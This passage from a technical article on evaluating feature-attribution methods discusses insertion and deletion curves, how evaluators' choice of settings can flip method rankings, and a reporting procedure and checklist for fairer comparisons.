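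An applicant who wants to know what would change the decision should rely on deletion, as should a developer who suspects that a watermark causes an error and wants to know whether removing it fixes the prediction. In both cases, the method used to remove features should imitate a change that someone could actually make. The number of features that must be removed before the decision flips is a more direct measure than the area under the curve, which averages over many removals that nobody intends to make.

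Evaluators should use insertion when they want to know whether the highlighted features are enough to produce the model's decision. For example, an auditor might ask whether the model gives the same diagnosis when everything but the marked part of an X-ray is replaced with filler. Before trusting the answer, the auditor should check that the model doesn't give that diagnosis from the filler alone.

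Some questions need both tests. Shanklin and colleagues mention a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. A good insertion result would show that the lesion is enough for the model to make the diagnosis. It wouldn't rule out that a hospital label in the corner is also enough, in which case the model would give the same diagnosis without the lesion. A deletion test that removes the lesion could reveal this.

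An evaluator could abuse the argument from use by running both tests and then describing a use that justifies reporting the more favorable result. Writing down the intended claim before computing any scores guards against this.

### Settings chosen to favour a method

Fixing the order in advance still leaves other settings free. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, searched for settings that would improve a result. They compared LRP, saliency and Kernel SHAP using complete deletion curves on MNIST, FashionMNIST, PneumoniaMNIST (small chest X-rays) and ImageNet. Their search allowed 18 combinations of choices common in the literature, with three batch sizes, three fills (two kinds of noise, and blur) and attributions with or without normalisation.

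Changing the fill was enough to reverse the result on MNIST, where a lower score is better:

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moves from last place to first. An author who reported only the blurred version would have broken no convention.

One of the searches improved a single method's score as far as possible, and the scores fell by 66% to 82%. These drops overstate the problem because the areas are probably sums over the steps instead of averages, since they are far above 1. Doubling the batch size would then roughly halve the area even if the model responded in the same way.

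A second search was for settings that favoured one method over the others, which is the more serious kind of manipulation. On PneumoniaMNIST, each of the three methods ranked first in some setting. On MNIST, the search found settings where LRP ranked first, but none where Kernel SHAP did. Saliency stayed first on FashionMNIST and ImageNet in every setting for which the paper lists scores.

Their remedy is to rank the methods in every combination of settings and average the ranks, so a method has to do well across all the settings to score well. Averaged over the four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41, where lower is better. The standard deviations were between 0.14 and 0.31, so LRP's lead over Kernel SHAP means little. Saliency also had the worst average rank on ImageNet, despite winning in all the listed ImageNet settings. If both results are right, it must lose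 in other settings, and the search didn't find the most damaging ones.

Average ranks depend on which settings the evaluator includes. Two of the three fills here are noise, so noise counts twice as much as blur. Adding or dropping an attribution method can also change the ranks of the rest, as Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge, and the computation grows with every new option. More fundamentally, an average hides cases where the answer depends on the fill, as in the linear example.

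Wickstrøm and colleagues always removed the most relevant features first. They name the removal order as another setting to include, which would double the number of combinations an author could choose from.

### What to report

The following procedure leaves less room for such choices and lets a reader work out why two tests disagree.

1. State the claim under test before running anything. This stops the evaluator from choosing the question after seeing the answer.
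2. Give the insertion and deletion AUCs under one named operator, with complete curves and the same batches. A conflict then can't come from a change of filler or an early stop.
3. Give the sum and the difference of the two areas. The difference is SRG, and the sum shows how far interactions push a method towards doing well on one test at the expense of the other.
4. Give the area for random orders, averaged over several draws. A positive SRG only means that insertion exceeds deletion, and both areas could still lie on the same side of the random one. In that case the method beats chance on one test and not on the other.
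5. Repeat the tests with several operators that differ in how much they remove, such as patches from another image, the dataset mean and inpainting. The random-order area indicates how quickly each one destroys the original prediction. List the ranking under each operator, and mark any attribution method that uses the same operator as the test.
6. State whether the curves show probabilities or logits, and for which class. Features can interact on one scale and add up on the other, so the choice can create a conflict.
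7. Give the uncertainty of the difference between methods, computed image by image. All methods see the same images, so subtracting their scores on each image removes the variation between easy and hard ones.

The results of Novello and colleagues for RISE and the more accurate version of HSIC show what the third and seventh items add:

| Network | Method | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Sum | Difference |
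|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | RISE | 0.554 | 0.114 | 0.668 | 0.440 |
| ResNet50 | HSIC | 0.481 | 0.105 | 0.586 | 0.376 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.485 | 0.106 | 0.591 | 0.379 |
| VGG16 | HSIC | 0.395 | 0.099 | 0.494 | 0.296 |

The published scores for the two tests rank RISE and HSIC in opposite orders on both networks, but one lead is much larger than the other. On VGG16, RISE leads by 0.090 on insertion, with a published margin of about 0.01 for each method. HSIC leads by only 0.007 on deletion, with a margin of 0.004 for each. If those margins are standard errors and the scores are treated as independent, the deletion lead is only slightly larger than its uncertainty. Comparing the methods image by image might show a clear deletion lead or none. Without that comparison, a reader can be confident that RISE is better on insertion, but not that the tests conflict.

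Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that overlaps with this procedure but mostly concerns the attribution method. Authors who follow it report the model and the output they are explaining, what counts as a feature, the reference values, the value function and the path or sampling scheme. They also report the method's mathematical guarantees, its approximation error and random seeds, a sanity check, evaluation metrics and known failure modes.

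The difference matters most in the item on metrics. That item calls for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and "insertion/deletion AUC" is one of several options for faithfulness. A study could arguably comply by reporting only deletion, with whichever filler favours its method. The checklist requires the reference values behind the attribution but doesn't separately call for the operator used in the test, and a reader needs both to see whether they match.

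The checklist goes further in other respects. Its sanity check tests whether randomising the model's weights or training data changes the heatmap, which neither curve does directly. Its stability measure shows whether a tiny change to the input alters the heatmap. The checklist also requires authors to disclose whether they used signed or absolute attributions, which affects both curves.

Sarpong and Commey add a short routine for cases where two attribution methods disagree, which also works when two tests conflict. The evaluator first confirms that both use the same model output and the same size of feature, then compares their value functions and reference values, and then estimates the approximation error of each. The disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after all three checks.
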